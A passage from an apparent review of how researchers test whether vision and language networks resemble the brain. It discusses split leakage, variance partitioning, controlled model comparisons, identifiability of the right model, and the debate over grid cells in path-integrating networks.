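Some newer tests measure which parts of the brain's response a network predicts. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, analysed the responses of eight people to 515 photographs, each shown at least three times. They first identified patterns of activity across voxels that one set of presentations could predict in another. They then fitted a mapping from a network to the voxels and measured how much of each pattern the predictions covered. These measurements make up the network's recovery profile.

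To illustrate coverage, suppose an area has only two voxels, and its most reliable pattern is a response in the first voxel and none in the second. If the network's predictions always raise or lower both responses by the same amount, they cover half of that pattern. If the predictions can change the first voxel's response on its own, they cover all of it.

The study used other people's brains as a standard. Predictions of one person's responses from another's covered 96 per cent of the most reliable pattern and 87 per cent of the top ten, weighted by reliability. The study then identified 29 pairs of trained and untrained versions of the same network that predicted a brain area almost equally well. Their accuracy differed by only 0.0024 on average, but the trained networks covered more of the reliable patterns, by an average of 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1.

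Nakamura and colleagues judged the size of these differences by comparing them with the differences between human brains that predicted a person about equally well. Nine in ten of the differences between brains were below 0.035. All 29 pairs of trained and untrained networks would have counted as ties on an ordinary score, but the difference exceeded 0.035 in 23 pairs, and in 21 of these it favoured the trained network.

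The study covers only V1 to V4, so it can't show whether the same is true in IT, where training matters more. Coverage also means only that a network's predictions can vary along a pattern, and they may still get the pattern wrong for particular pictures. A high recovery profile is therefore a useful addition to a good accuracy score but can't replace it.

Another approach is to use a sparse mapping, which limits how many units the regression can use. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026), in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*, mainly present a new way to train networks one stage at a time, but they also test how many units a network needs to predict a neuron. For each neuron, they selected between 5 and 1,000 units using a penalty that sets most weights to exactly zero, then fitted a ridge regression to those units alone.

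Trained and random networks generally differed most when the regression could use only a few units. In V1, the gap between the random network and one trained to recognise objects narrowed only when the regression could use hundreds of units. Yerxa and colleagues conclude that random networks predict neurons by combining many weakly useful features, whereas trained networks have fewer, more informative ones. A regression on thousands of units hides this difference. It also leaves many weights poorly constrained, which can cause problems when researchers use the model to design new images.

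However, sparse mappings test whether the useful information sits in a few individual units as well as whether the network has it. Rotating the network's axes can therefore lower its score, as it can with one-to-one matching, but makes no difference to ordinary regression. This extra requirement is reasonable if you think individual units should correspond to individual neurons. If you think only the population as a whole matters, a low sparse score is no reason to reject a network.

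### Is "generic" a defect?

Some features, such as brightness gradients, are generic because any network has them, even with random weights. Others, such as groupings like animals and food, are generic because nearly every network learns them from photographs. If a network's score comes mostly from brightness and contrast, as it may in V1, we can infer very little from it about what the network has learned. In IT, much of the score seems to come from learned features, so we can infer something about what the network has learned, but much the same would be true of most trained networks.

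If a network and the brain use the same features, the similarity is real even if many other networks share it. Mice, rabbits and people all have hearts with four chambers, which is a good reason to study hearts in animals but doesn't tell you whether a mouse or a rabbit is the better model of a human heart. Generic features are not a problem for someone who only wants to predict brain responses. They may even be what a theory of vision should explain first. Chen and Bonner suggest that they could be an efficient way to encode natural images, or that they could correspond to the objects and materials in a scene.

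Researchers have often argued that because a network trained on a certain task predicts IT well, the brain probably learned through a similar task. If networks trained on other tasks have the same brain-like features, the network's prediction score can't support that conclusion. Chen and Bonner don't think researchers should stop comparing architectures and tasks, since networks with the same core features still differed in their RSA scores. But evidence for a particular design has to come from what its network predicts beyond what the shared features predict.

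The same applies to claims about particular concepts. A network that separates animals from food has something in common with human vision, and probably with almost every other network trained on photographs. A score that depends on five or ten broad dimensions is too coarse to show whether the network would group a toy dog or a live lobster the way a person would.

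## Language models and simple word-level explanations

A photograph's brightness and contrast predict activity in V1 surprisingly well. Sentences have equally simple features, namely their length, their place in a passage and the words they contain. A language model's activations encode all of these, so a high brain predictivity score might reflect little else. Researchers have tested this possibility most thoroughly on the results of *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), an influential study.

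The study compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. In the main set, ten people read short passages in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. In the others, five people with electrodes on the surface of the brain read 52 separate sentences, and five people listened to eight stories in a scanner. The best model, GPT2-XL, which was trained to predict the next word of a text, accounted for 100 per cent of the explainable variance in one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, which Schrimpf and colleagues took as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how the brain understands language. Even untrained models predicted brain responses surprisingly well. This suggested that the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, might be brain-like before it learns anything.

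GPT2-XL is tiny by current standards, so these claims are now mainly of historical interest as claims about the best models. But several later studies used the same recordings and testing method, and the problems critics found in them can affect any model.

### How neighbouring sentences leak into the test

Brain recordings change slowly. A voxel's signal may stay high throughout one passage and low throughout the next because the reader has become less alert or the scanner's baseline has drifted. Neighbouring sentences therefore tend to get similar responses, whatever they are about.

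Schrimpf and colleagues used shuffled splits, which assign sentences to the training and test sets at random. Suppose a voxel's responses to the four sentences of a passage about beekeeping are 2.1, 2.3, 2.2 and 2.4, and to those of a passage about castles are −1.0, −1.2, −0.9 and −1.1. A shuffled split might hold back the third sentence of each passage. Someone who had never read either passage could predict the missing responses well by averaging the other three, which gives 2.27 for beekeeping and −1.1 for castles. A contiguous split would hold back the whole castle passage, leaving no neighbouring sentences to average.

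In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) built a model that contains no information about words. It gives each sentence its own feature, which has a high value for that sentence and lower values for its neighbours in the same passage. Sentences from different passages share no features. Under shuffled splits, the model predicted the fMRI responses to the passages better than GPT2-XL did. It also accounted for most of the variance that GPT2-XL explained: 82 per cent in an experiment with 384 sentences and 63 per cent in another with 243. For the stories, its R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL. The electrode recordings were less affected, perhaps because they drift less, but the model still accounted for 57 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained.

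Under contiguous splits, the wordless model scores zero because the features of a test passage never appear in training. GPT2-XL still explained 3 to 4 per cent of the raw variance in the passage data, so the leak did not account for all of its score.

Leakage raises some scores more than others, so it can distort comparisons between models. With shuffled splits, GPT2-XL's early and late layers predicted the passage data best and its middle layers worst. Contiguous splits reversed this order. The correlation between the two sets of layer scores was −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other.

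However, the wordless model doesn't measure only drift. Sentences in a passage share a topic, so some of the responses it predicts may be responses to that topic, such as beekeeping. Shuffled splits also have the advantage that the training set covers every topic in the test set. But the passage dataset contains three or four passages on each topic, so researchers can hold out a whole passage and still train on others about the same topic.

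### Variance partitioning

With the leak closed, the next question is what GPT2-XL's remaining score consists of. Researchers on both sides of the debate answer such questions with variance partitioning, which compares separate regressions with a joint one. They fit one regression to some simple features, one to the language model's activations and one to both together, then calculate R² on the test data for each:

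unique to the language model = R²(both) − R²(simple)

unique to the simple features = R²(both) − R²(model)

shared = R²(simple) + R²(model) − R²(both)

Feghhi and colleagues started with each sentence's length and its position in the passage, then added static word embeddings. A static embedding represents a word with the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so "mouse" has one list for both the rodent and the computer device. In the 384-sentence experiment, these simple features explained 0.0285 of the variance, GPT2-XL explained 0.0315, and the two together explained 0.0362. GPT2-XL therefore explained 0.0077 that the simple features did not, and the other 0.0238 was shared. By these figures, the simple features account for 76 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained (0.0238/0.0315). Feghhi and colleagues calculated the percentage for each participant and then averaged, which gave 81 per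 cent.

Adding features one set at a time shows where the score comes from:

| Features in the comparison | Share of GPT2-XL's explained variance, 384 sentences | Share, 243 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| The above plus static word embeddings | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| The above plus separate embeddings for each sense of a word | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| The above plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

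The last two sets of features depend on context. The word senses distinguish the animal mouse from the computer mouse, and the structure features are GPT2-XL's own activations, averaged over 100 sentences with the same grammar but different words. Together they added less than ten percentage points in either experiment. Feghhi and colleagues got similar results with RoBERTa-Large, which learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In the electrode recordings, a word's position in its sentence alone accounted for 82 per cent of GPT2-XL's explained variance. For the stories, GPT2-XL did no better than predicting the average response every time.

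Length and position accounted for 98 per cent of the variance explained by the untrained model in one passage experiment and 100 per cent in the other. Adding the untrained model to these two features did not significantly improve prediction for any voxel.

A network with random weights can encode a sentence's length and position without any training. GPT2-XL's nonlinear step turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. Feghhi and colleagues summed the activations for all the tokens in a sentence, so this small surplus grew with the sentence's length. GPT2-XL also adds to each token a list of numbers that depends on the token's position in the text. In the untrained model these numbers are random but the same for every passage, so the second sentences of different passages get somewhat similar activations. Neither property is evidence that transformers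 process language as brains do.

### Better word prediction and better brain prediction

The most influential claim from 2021 was that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain activity better. The same group tested this claim on 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a 2025 preprint titled *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*.

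With contiguous splits, the correlation was significant in all three datasets, but only when the comparison included static word embeddings, which are poor at predicting both the next word and brain activity. Among the 34 models that take context into account, the correlation was not significant in any dataset. A few models that score much lower than the rest on both measures will produce a positive correlation overall, even if there is no trend among the rest.

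Two other results from 2021 failed to hold up. The ranking of context-sensitive models on one dataset predicted their ranking on another in only one of nine comparisons. And models like GPT2-XL, which read only from left to right, lost their advantage over bidirectional models, which also use the words that follow. Part of that advantage had come from taking the activations at the last token of each sentence. With this method, left-to-right models beat bidirectional ones significantly in 51 per cent of comparisons on the passage data. When Hadidi and colleagues averaged or summed the activations over all the tokens instead, the figure fell below 10 per cent.

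The paper limits the scope of its claims. Of 28 studies it reviewed that used other recordings, only one had used shuffled splits. Studies with longer stories and more data often find that models that predict words better also predict brain activity better. With only a few hundred sentences, a regression on a large model's activations can easily overfit, which may have hidden a real advantage of the larger models. The correlation is therefore unproven on the recordings that made it famous, though evidence from other recordings tends to support it.

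The link between word prediction and brain predictivity may also hold only up to a point. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models through training and found that the link faded once the models surpassed human language proficiency. In a shorter paper on the same work, AlKhamissi (2025) reports a strong correlation over roughly the first 2 billion tokens of training and a weaker one as training continued to about 300 billion. Similarly, gains in vision models' accuracy eventually stopped bringing gains in IT predictivity.

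Even a solid correlation wouldn't show that the brain learns by predicting words. To guess the next word well, a model has to pick up parts of speech, the topic and which noun a pronoun refers to. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) argues that these general-purpose features could explain the match with the brain, whatever the brain's own goal is. Researchers who believe the brain predicts upcoming words have more direct evidence. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022) reports neural signs of prediction before a word begins. *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain* (2023) added the embeddings of upcoming words to a model's activations. This improved predictions of fMRI responses, most of all when the added words reached eight words ahead, or about three seconds. Like variance partitioning,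 this method compares scores with and without a set of features, and it has the same weakness. Upcoming words also carry information about the present topic, which the brain could represent without predicting them.

### Sentences with the same words and different meanings

*Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* (2024) concluded that the mapping from language models to the brain relies on the meanings of content words and is little affected by word order. However, it used shuffled train-test splits on the passage data. Hadidi and colleagues found that sentence position and word count accounted for about 55 per cent of the variance explained by static embeddings in those data, and for over 80 per cent of the variance explained by features of sentence structure. They concluded that these recordings are unsuitable for separating the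 effects of meaning from those of grammar.

A better test needs sentences that differ in structure but not in vocabulary. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026), a news report on one such experiment, gives the example of "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) describes the experiment, in which thirty people read 108 sentences in a high-resolution fMRI scanner. The sentences came in six sets, and those within each set used mostly the same words. One set included "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

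Fodor and colleagues used RSA to compare the brain responses with four kinds of model. The first averaged static word embeddings and so ignored word order. The second was a group of five transformers. The third, a hybrid, used GPT-4 to label each word's role, such as who acts and who receives, and kept a separate embedding for each role. The fourth represented a sentence as a graph of linked concepts. They also asked 502 people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning.

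Across all 5,778 pairs of sentences, every model correlated positively with the brain, because most pairs have different words and every model can detect that. The models separated on the 918 pairs from within the same set:

| Model | Correlation with brain responses | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word embeddings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 |
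| Hybrid with labelled roles | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| Concept graph | 0.047 | 0.533 |

The correlations are negative because a model that relies mainly on vocabulary represents sentences with swapped roles as nearly identical, while brain responses to those sentences differ more than responses to many other pairs. Transformers did better than averaged word vectors but still gave too little weight to the swapped roles.

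This is good evidence that the distances between a transformer's sentence representations differ from those in the fMRI data, but weaker evidence that transformers represent meaning differently from people. The best model's correlation with the brain data was only 0.070, and the correlation for people's own similarity ratings was almost zero, lower than the hybrid's. A model can therefore correlate poorly with the brain data and still represent meaning much as people do. The transformers matched people's ratings nearly as well as the hybrid did. When GPT-4 was asked to rate the pairs directly, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.838, the highest of any method.

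Fodor and colleagues say that transformers encode who did what to whom, and GPT-4 supplied the role labels for the hybrid. They claim that transformers don't combine this information with word meanings as the brain does. RSA is suited to testing that claim, but a regression could give more weight to weak features that encode roles, so the same transformer might still predict brain activity well. Assessing an earlier version, *When word order matters* (2025), *eLife*'s editors called the evidence solid but noted that the stimuli were highly controlled and that some analyses could be more thorough.

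### Letters, sounds and harsher controls

Researchers can also remove a feature from the model and test whether its predictions get worse. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models trained only on text that could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. The models encode the number of letters in a word, and the auditory cortex responds to the word's sounds. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, so the models' information about word length helps predict the cortex's activity. When Toneva's group located and disrupted that information, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex.

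This experiment shows that the model's predictions depended on word length, whereas variance partitioning shows only that word length could have produced similar ones. But the group knew what to disrupt because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Toneva warns that similar correlations may go unnoticed in brain areas that nobody understands yet.

One response is to use many controls at once, without first guessing which confound is responsible. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) did this with a set of tests called L-PACT. A model's activations had to predict brain recordings better than simple features and better than the best of several severe controls. These included activations shifted in time so that they no longer lined up with the words, and random features that changed just as smoothly. The model also had to reproduce the relations among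 brain areas, lose accuracy selectively when Jia removed a particular kind of information, and come close enough to the reliability of the brain data. None of the 146 final results passed any of these tests, and Jia classified all of them as explained by controls.

It is possible to pass all four tests, since an artificial signal that Jia planted in simulated data did so. A brain recording used in place of the model passed the test of relations among areas in one dataset but not in another.

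Even so, the unanimous result is limited evidence. One dataset, which recorded the brain's magnetic fields, supplied 134 of the 146 results. All six language models were small; the largest had 1.7 billion weights. In the first stage, only 35 of 414 comparisons showed a positive correlation between predicted and recorded responses, so in most cases there was no successful prediction for the controls to explain. A model with a small but real advantage could also lose by chance, because it had to beat the best of several noisy controls. Some controls, such as a model's own activations with the layer labels swapped, also contain language information. Jia acknowledges that severe controls can absorb real language signal and doesn't claim that language models and brains are unrelated.

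### When a control removes real signal

The same objection applies to variance partitioning. Suppose a voxel responds only to a sentence's grammatical complexity, and a language model measures this perfectly. Longer sentences are usually more complex, so suppose the correlation between length and complexity is 0.8. Length will then explain 0.8 squared, or 64 per cent, of the voxel's variance, and the analysis will class all of this as shared. Length appears to account for nearly two thirds of the model's success, although the voxel doesn't respond to it.

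As people read a sentence, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word. The researchers who first reported this linked it to the building up of the sentence's meaning. A word's position predicts the rise very well but may not cause it. Hadidi and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether the brain represents position itself, the meaning that accumulates with it, or both.

Variance partitioning can also err in the other direction. If a voxel responds to the number of letters and the researcher controls only for the number of words, a language model that encodes letters will appear to make a unique contribution. A unique part therefore doesn't prove that the model has captured something deep. When the shared part is large, researchers can't tell from the recordings which of the two explanations is right. This is a serious problem for the argument from brain predictivity to human-like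 language, which needs evidence against the simple explanation, but it doesn't refute the argument.

Defenders therefore need results that simple features would have trouble producing, and some exist. *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (De Varda, Malik-Moraleda et al., 2026) reports that, in a study of speakers of 21 languages, encoding models fitted to brain responses in some languages predicted responses in others without further training. Drift between neighbouring sentences can't explain this, because no data from the test language were used to fit the models. Word meanings could still explain it, because multilingual models give translations of a word similar representations.

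Early studies found that language models predicted the two halves of the brain about equally well, even though language depends mostly on the left. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* (2026) reports that a difference between the hemispheres emerges during training as the models get better at grammar. Length and position probably don't explain this difference, because even an untrained model encodes them. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, models trained to predict brain recordings badly while keeping their ability to model text did worse on linguistic tasks. This also suggests that brain predictivity involves more than next-word prediction.

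High dimensionality doesn't seem to fully explain the correlations between language models and fMRI responses either. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that these correlations remained after the number of dimensions was reduced, and also with new measures of similarity.

These findings make it unlikely that language models predict the brain only through drift, sentence length and position. Word meaning is harder to exclude, but it would do less to undermine brain predictivity as a measure of quality, since a model that captures word meanings as people do has learned something important about language. However, static embeddings also capture much of word meaning, so a score based mainly on it is not evidence of the abilities a language model has beyond representing word meaning.

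Some researchers draw the stronger conclusion that language models and brains share computational principles. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, replies that alignment alone can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one. This would be true even if a language model's unique contribution were large. Two systems could both encode who bit whom, one by building a tree of phrases and the other by comparing every word with every other, and regressions on each system's activations might predict the same voxels equally well.

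## What comparisons across many models can establish

When two networks predict the same voxels in different ways, their scores can't show which is closer to the brain. Researchers have therefore tested many networks and looked for properties that correlate with higher scores. If recurrent networks predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex better than networks without feedback, that might suggest feedback matters there.

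What a comparison of networks can establish depends on how they differ. A single network without feedback that scores as high as any other shows that feedback isn't necessary for that score. If two networks differ only in feedback and one scores reliably higher, feedback caused the difference, at least in networks like those two. But if the networks also differ in size, training images and task, any of these could explain a correlation between feedback and score.

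Researchers have often drawn conclusions about the brain's wiring from such scores. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) gives two examples. Kar and colleagues argued in 2019 that the ventral stream has recurrent connections, partly because recurrent networks predicted its responses better. Nonaka and colleagues found in 2021 that purely feedforward networks matched the brain better than networks with branches or connections that skip layers, and concluded that feedforward connections are important in the brain. Both conclusions may be true, but inferring them from these scores requires assuming that similar responses imply similar wiring.

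### Different architectures with similar scores

Storrs and colleagues compared nine convolutional networks with between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 million and 138 million weights. All had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, so they differed mainly in architecture. The brain data came from 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places during fMRI. The team used RSA to measure how closely the distances between pictures in each network matched those in the brain, across all 1,891 pairs.

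To allow for networks that have the right features in the wrong proportions, Storrs and colleagues reduced each layer to 100 principal components and gave each component a weight that made the distances fit the brain data better. They then tested the result on people and pictures that they had not used for fitting. The networks accounted for these average shares of the explainable variance:

| | Original proportions | Reweighted components |
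|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
| Trained networks | 19% | 48% |

Training alone added 7 percentage points and reweighting alone added 9, but together they added 36. This suggests that training on ImageNet produces many of the features that IT uses, but in different proportions.

Reweighting also made the networks' scores more alike. Before reweighting, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than individual people did, but afterwards none did. MobileNet scored lowest of the nine before training and highest after training and reweighting, so an architecture's score before training is a poor guide to its score afterwards.

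Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy was significantly related to the scores. However, with only nine networks, an ordinary correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The correlation with accuracy was −0.38 before reweighting and 0.32 after, so the data are compatible with a moderate trend in either direction.

Storrs and colleagues concluded that the networks' shared features matter more than their differences. All nine networks pass a picture through many layers of filters, and each filter covers a small part of the picture. The results show that a network doesn't need 201 layers, or any other feature peculiar to one of the nine, to reach these scores. But they can't show that the shared design is necessary, because none of the nine lacked it. Han and colleagues later tested vision transformers, which split a picture into patches and can combine information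 from all of them at every layer. These predicted macaque IT about as well as convolutional networks did, so small local filters probably aren't necessary either.

Networks can also tie because they all fail in the same way. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI, using both real and artificial objects. The networks fully captured the lower-level representations of real objects but not the higher-level ones. For artificial objects, they fully captured neither. Architecture, training and recurrence made little difference. Storrs and colleagues had also warned that their 62 pictures might not reveal what the networks lacked, so a better model of the ventral stream might exist.

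### Changing one thing at a time

Conwell and colleagues separated the effects of architecture, training objective and training images in a 2024 study. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, describe it as the most comprehensive controlled comparison of vision models so far. According to them, the study found that convolutional networks and vision transformers predicted the human ventral stream about equally well when their training was matched, and that the objective and the images had more influence than the architecture.

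This is much better evidence than a correlation among networks that differ in many ways at once. It also fits Gokce and Schrimpf's finding that adding training images helped more than enlarging the network, although switching from ImageNet to EcoSet made little difference in their experiments. The choice of images can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which collections are compared.

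Baghel and colleagues made two controlled comparisons of their own, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp many times a second. Ten people had seen 16,540 pictures for fitting the model and 200 more, 80 times each, for testing it. The first row below changes the training objective and the second changes the architecture:

| Networks | What they share | What differs | Peak correlation with EEG |
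|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and MoCo-v1 | ResNet-50 architecture | Learning from category labels, or from pictures without labels | 0.670 and 0.673 |
| CLIP-RN50 and CLIP-ViT | Learning to match pictures with captions | Convolutional network or transformer | 0.659 and 0.476 |

These results contradict Conwell and colleagues less than they seem to. Architecture appears to matter and the objective doesn't, but about nine tenths of the gap between the two networks came from the choice of features. The transformer's score of 0.476 came from its summary token, a single list of numbers for the whole picture, while the convolutional network's features included separate activations for different places in the picture. When Baghel and colleagues also kept the transformer's activations for every patch, its score rose to 0.640 and the gap shrank from 0.183 to 0.019.

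Baghel and colleagues argue that architecture still matters later in the brain's response. The scores peaked about 115 milliseconds after a picture appeared and were highest at the back of the head, where early visual areas lie. After about 200 milliseconds, the transformers' deeper layers matched the EEG better than the convolutional networks' did. They suggest that networks trained to classify discard information that doesn't help separate the categories. This can't be the whole explanation, because the deep layers of MoCo-v1 and CLIP-RN50 also did worse, and neither network was trained to classify.

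Comparing a controlled pair of networks can isolate the effect of one change, but only in the setting tested. Changing the objective made little difference to ResNet-50's overall EEG score, for example, but it might matter more in a transformer. Two networks with the same architecture can also differ because of their random starting weights. Storrs and colleagues had only one trained copy of each architecture, so they couldn't separate the effects of architecture from those of starting weights.

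### Correlations among downloaded models

Most large comparisons use networks that other people trained for other purposes, so a difference in training data can look like an effect of architecture. Suppose that brain predictivity depends only on training data, and that networks trained on a large collection of images score 0.50 while those trained on a small one score 0.44. If eight of ten transformers but only two of ten convolutional networks used the large collection, the transformers would average 0.488 and the convolutional networks 0.452, even though architecture has no effect.

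A gap of 0.036 would look substantial on a real benchmark. Han and colleagues scored 15 networks on Brain-Score's macaque recordings and found a standard deviation across networks of only 0.016 for IT, 0.023 for V4 and 0.021 for V2. When scores are this close, small effects of training data, layer choice or feature selection can reorder the ranking.

A regression that includes both training data and architecture could remove the confound, but some combinations of the two may not exist, even in a collection as varied as Höfling and colleagues', because it contains only designs that somebody had a reason to build. If every transformer in a collection had been trained on the large set of images and every convolutional network on the small one, no statistical correction could separate the two effects.

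The networks aren't independent of one another. The 15 that Han and colleagues scored included four ResNets, three VGG networks and four vision transformers of the same basic design, all trained on ImageNet. If the ResNets do well, that is closer to one observation than to four. A significance test that counts each network separately will therefore make a trend look more certain than it is.

The range of scores was narrow except in V1. The top three networks there were VOneNets, whose first stage reproduces known properties of V1. Two of them were modified versions of AlexNet and ResNet-50, and the comparison also included the ordinary versions, which makes it much more likely that the added stage was responsible for the higher scores.

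*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) reports that IT predictivity fell as ImageNet accuracy rose across 135 networks, as it did among the more accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested. This trend alone doesn't show that accuracy reduces predictivity, because the more accurate networks may also have been larger, newer or trained differently. The same study found that harmonizing networks with human vision partly reversed the decline. Because that result comes from changing the training, it is stronger evidence about a cause, but it doesn't explain why the original networks had got worse.

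Networks that seem very different may also share features because researchers trained them with similar methods. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for solutions that ordinary training doesn't find. Their method starts with a trained network and finds directions in which its weights can change with little effect on its outputs. It takes a small step in one of those directions, corrects any change in the outputs and repeats the process many times.

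Altering vision transformers trained on ImageNet produced representations that differed more from the original network's than those of any separately trained network tested, including ones with other architectures and objectives. A smaller network that had to remember three binary values originally held each of the eight possible memories as a fixed pattern of activity. In one altered version, the activity kept drifting within eight separate regions, yet the network still gave the right answers.

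If a hundred trained networks all represent pictures similarly, the task may require that representation, or the usual training method may favour it. Their similarity alone therefore doesn't show that a hard task leaves few solutions. A defender of that claim can reply that the altered networks match the original only on the inputs that Huang and colleagues checked. Some of the altered memory networks behaved differently when the researchers disturbed their activity or made them remember for longer, so a more demanding task might rule them out.

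### Testing the method on a known network

Nobody knows which network, if any, computes as the brain does, so a brain benchmark can't show how often the wrong model scores highest. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and tested which of six candidate models predicted them best. One candidate had the target's architecture but, in nearly every case, different starting weights, and it should predict the units best if the method works.

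With ridge regression, the network that shared the target's architecture usually had the highest median score. But for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, a network with a different architecture scored higher. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, predicted some layers of ResNet18, which has no feedback, better than a second ResNet18 did. A researcher who didn't know the target's architecture might have concluded that it was recurrent. With CKA, the right architecture scored highest every time, though some of the wrong ones came close.

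Han and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on how well the method can identify an architecture, because the conditions were favourable. The target's responses contained no noise, the sample of 3,000 units was much larger than the few hundred sites in a typical brain dataset, and the right architecture was always among the candidates.

One study made the test more realistic by leaving out the target's exact architecture and trying to identify only whether the target was convolutional or a transformer. It compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets. The two families did not differ significantly for 10 of the target layers under regression, and for 15 under CKA. Variation within each family was often so large that the result could depend on which networks a researcher included.

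The pictures also affected how easy it was to identify the target. Han and colleagues measured this with an index:

identifiability = (m − n) / (m + n)

The index compares m, the score of the candidate with the right architecture, with n, the average score of the others. If m is 0.80 and n is 0.60, the index is 0.14. If n rises to 0.76, the index falls to about 0.03, even though the right candidate's score is unchanged. Photographs and images of synthetic objects gave higher index values than images of texture and noise, even for early layers. Brain-Score used texture and noise images for V1 and V2, so the networks' similar scores on V2 may partly reflect the choice of images.

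Using linear regression, AlexNet predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted the activity of another AlexNet with different starting weights. The comparison is rough because neurons and network units are different kinds of data. Still, it suggests that even a network with exactly the right design might score no higher than AlexNet, in which case linear regression scores would be of little use for identifying a better model.

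### Recovering the right model from noisy answers

A realistic test has to include the noise found in real data. Avitan and Golan ran such a test in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, using human judgements rather than brain recordings. Their data were 4.5 million answers from people who had seen three objects at a time and picked the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision networks so that its representation predicted these answers as well as possible.

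They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial answers. Suppose a network rates the similarity of a dog and a wolf at 2, and of each animal and a spoon at 0. The probability that it picks the spoon is:

P(spoon) = e^(2/T) / (e^(2/T) + e^(0/T) + e^(0/T))

T controls how variable the answers are. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the probability from 0.79 to 0.58. Avitan and Golan set T separately for each network so that its answers would be as variable as people's. One person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people 67.8 per cent of the time.

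Next, the researchers treated all 20 networks, including the one that had generated the answers, as candidates for explaining them. They fitted each one from scratch and tested it on new pictures. They repeated this 600 times for each size of dataset and counted how often the true source made the best predictions. Guessing would identify it 5 per cent of the time. With a few thousand answers, the success rate was below 20 per cent. It was still below 50 per cent with 100,000 answers, and it levelled off below 80 per cent even with 4.2 million.

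The errors followed a pattern in which one network, a ResNet-50 that OpenAI had trained on pictures and captions, often ranked first when another network had produced the answers. Four of the 20 networks ranked below second on average at predicting their own answers.

A network can be worse than another network at predicting its own answers because those answers come from its transformed representation, while each new fit starts from the original one. If the network needed a large transformation to match people's judgements, the new fit has to recover that transformation from noisy answers. A network whose original representation was already close to people's judgements needs less adjustment. Avitan and Golan found that networks that had changed more in the first fitting were indeed harder to identify, as were those with higher effective dimensionality after fitting.

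Giving every network the same number of features (500) didn't solve the problem. Adding ten more candidates lowered the success rate to about 70 per cent. Even when the researchers only had to identify the type of training objective, they were right 73.7 per cent of the time, and 70.3 per cent of the time for the type of architecture. Less flexible transformations made the source easier to identify but made the networks worse at predicting real people's answers.

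These percentages don't apply to brain predictivity. An odd-one-out answer is one choice from three, whereas a brain recording gives many continuous measurements for each picture, with different kinds of noise. Researchers would need similar simulations of neural data to know whether the problem is better or worse there. The true source is also always among the candidates in this test, which makes it easier in that respect than a real comparison, where every candidate may be wrong. Avitan and Golan suggest using pictures on which the candidates disagree, since these can separate networks that tie on ordinary pictures.

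### High scores for the wrong explanation

*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* argues against looking for the network with the highest score. In its first example, which concerns grid cells, the most predictive networks lacked key properties of the brain circuit they were supposed to explain. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex that become active at regularly spaced places as an animal moves around. These places form a hexagonal pattern, and the spacing differs between groups of grid cells.

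Several groups had reported that networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's speed and direction. In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues used such networks to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex. The predictions were accurate, and the researchers concluded that the networks were excellent models of the area. The result seemed to support the idea that brains have grid cells because animals need to integrate paths.

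Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested that idea in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) summarise the results in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Most of the networks learned path integration, but few developed anything like grid cells. Those that did had learned to produce an output that researchers had designed with the grid pattern built in. This output didn't improve path integration. It also fixed the grid's spacing, and the networks developed only one, whereas animals have several.

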